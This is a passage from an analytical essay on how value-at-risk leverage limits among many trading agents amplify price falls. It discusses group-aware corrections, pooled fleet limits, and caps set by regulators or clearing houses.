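Valuing each trader's sale separately still leaves out the effect of similar traders selling together. Suppose 100 identical agents with leverage of 9 would push the price down by 20% if they all sold. By the square-root rule, one agent selling alone would push it down by only 2%. That agent's leverage times its own impact is 0.18, which looks safe, but its leverage times the group's impact is 1.8, which means bankruptcy. In Rama Cont and Lakshithe Wagalath's model in *Running for the exit* (2013), a large fund's forced sales also make unrelated assets fall together.

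A VaR limit can account for the group's effect in a similar way. Traders would divide last period's volatility by the amplification their combined leverage caused, to find the volatility due to news. They would then choose the leverage that meets the limit after counting the amplification it will cause. In the one-asset market with outside volatility of 0.5%, memoryless traders who did this would reach the steady state of 55 in a single reset. The correction doesn't have to be exact. If traders thought the market was twice as liquid as it is, a small deviation would shrink by about 40% at each reset, whereas it would grow by 22% without any correction. The correction would not remove the amplification in the steady state.

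Unlike a longer memory, this change would benefit a trader who adopted it alone. In the market where leverage alternates between 73 and 35, a small trader with correct volatility forecasts would choose leverage of 34 when the others were at 73, and 81 when they were at 35. Its leverage would move opposite to theirs while it followed its own VaR limit. But it would need to know how much the others had borrowed, and public data on that are slow and incomplete. A regulator that collected positions could publish the total.

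### One limit for a whole fleet

An operator that runs many agents already knows their combined positions. It can value them as if they were all sold together. It can also spread out the agents' reset times, which steadies the market as long as they do not all reset early in a crisis. A limit on the combined positions also stops the operator from gaining borrowing capacity by splitting one agent into many.

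An operator can also reduce the fall in any one asset's price by pooling its agents' limits. Suppose ten agents each hold 100 of a different asset with equity of 10, and one of them loses 5. Under separate leverage limits of 10, that agent must sell 45 of its asset. Under a pooled limit of 10, the fleet must also sell 45 in total, but it can sell 4.5 of each asset. By the square-root rule, each price then falls about a third as far as the one asset's price would have fallen under separate limits, but nine assets with no bad news fall as well.

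Pooling can also increase borrowing. The combined VaR of ten unrelated positions is lower than the sum of their separate VaRs, so a pooled limit would let the fleet take larger positions. In the simulations by Corsi and colleagues, that kind of diversification made the market less stable. An operator could avoid this by also capping total holdings, with no allowance for diversification.

No single operator can do much to steady a market where others hold most of the leveraged assets. In the calmest market of the earlier examples, k was 4.07, and all leveraged traders together would have to cut their holdings to about a quarter for memoryless limits to be safe. An operator with 5% of the holdings could close its whole fleet and lower k only to about 3.9. A regulator, an exchange or a clearing house would have to set a limit that covers all similar agents, whoever runs them.

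The experiments with learning agents described earlier have not tested these remedies because they include no VaR limit. Barton and colleagues' observations of live agents suggest that a remedy written into the prompt would have little effect.

A fixed cap enforced by software looks the least vulnerable to learning, because an agent cannot loosen it by finding assets with low volatility estimates. The agent could still choose riskier assets within the cap. Slow adjustment looks the most vulnerable. If other agents learn that a fleet closes a tenth of its gap each day, they can work out how much it still has to sell, and they have several days to sell first.
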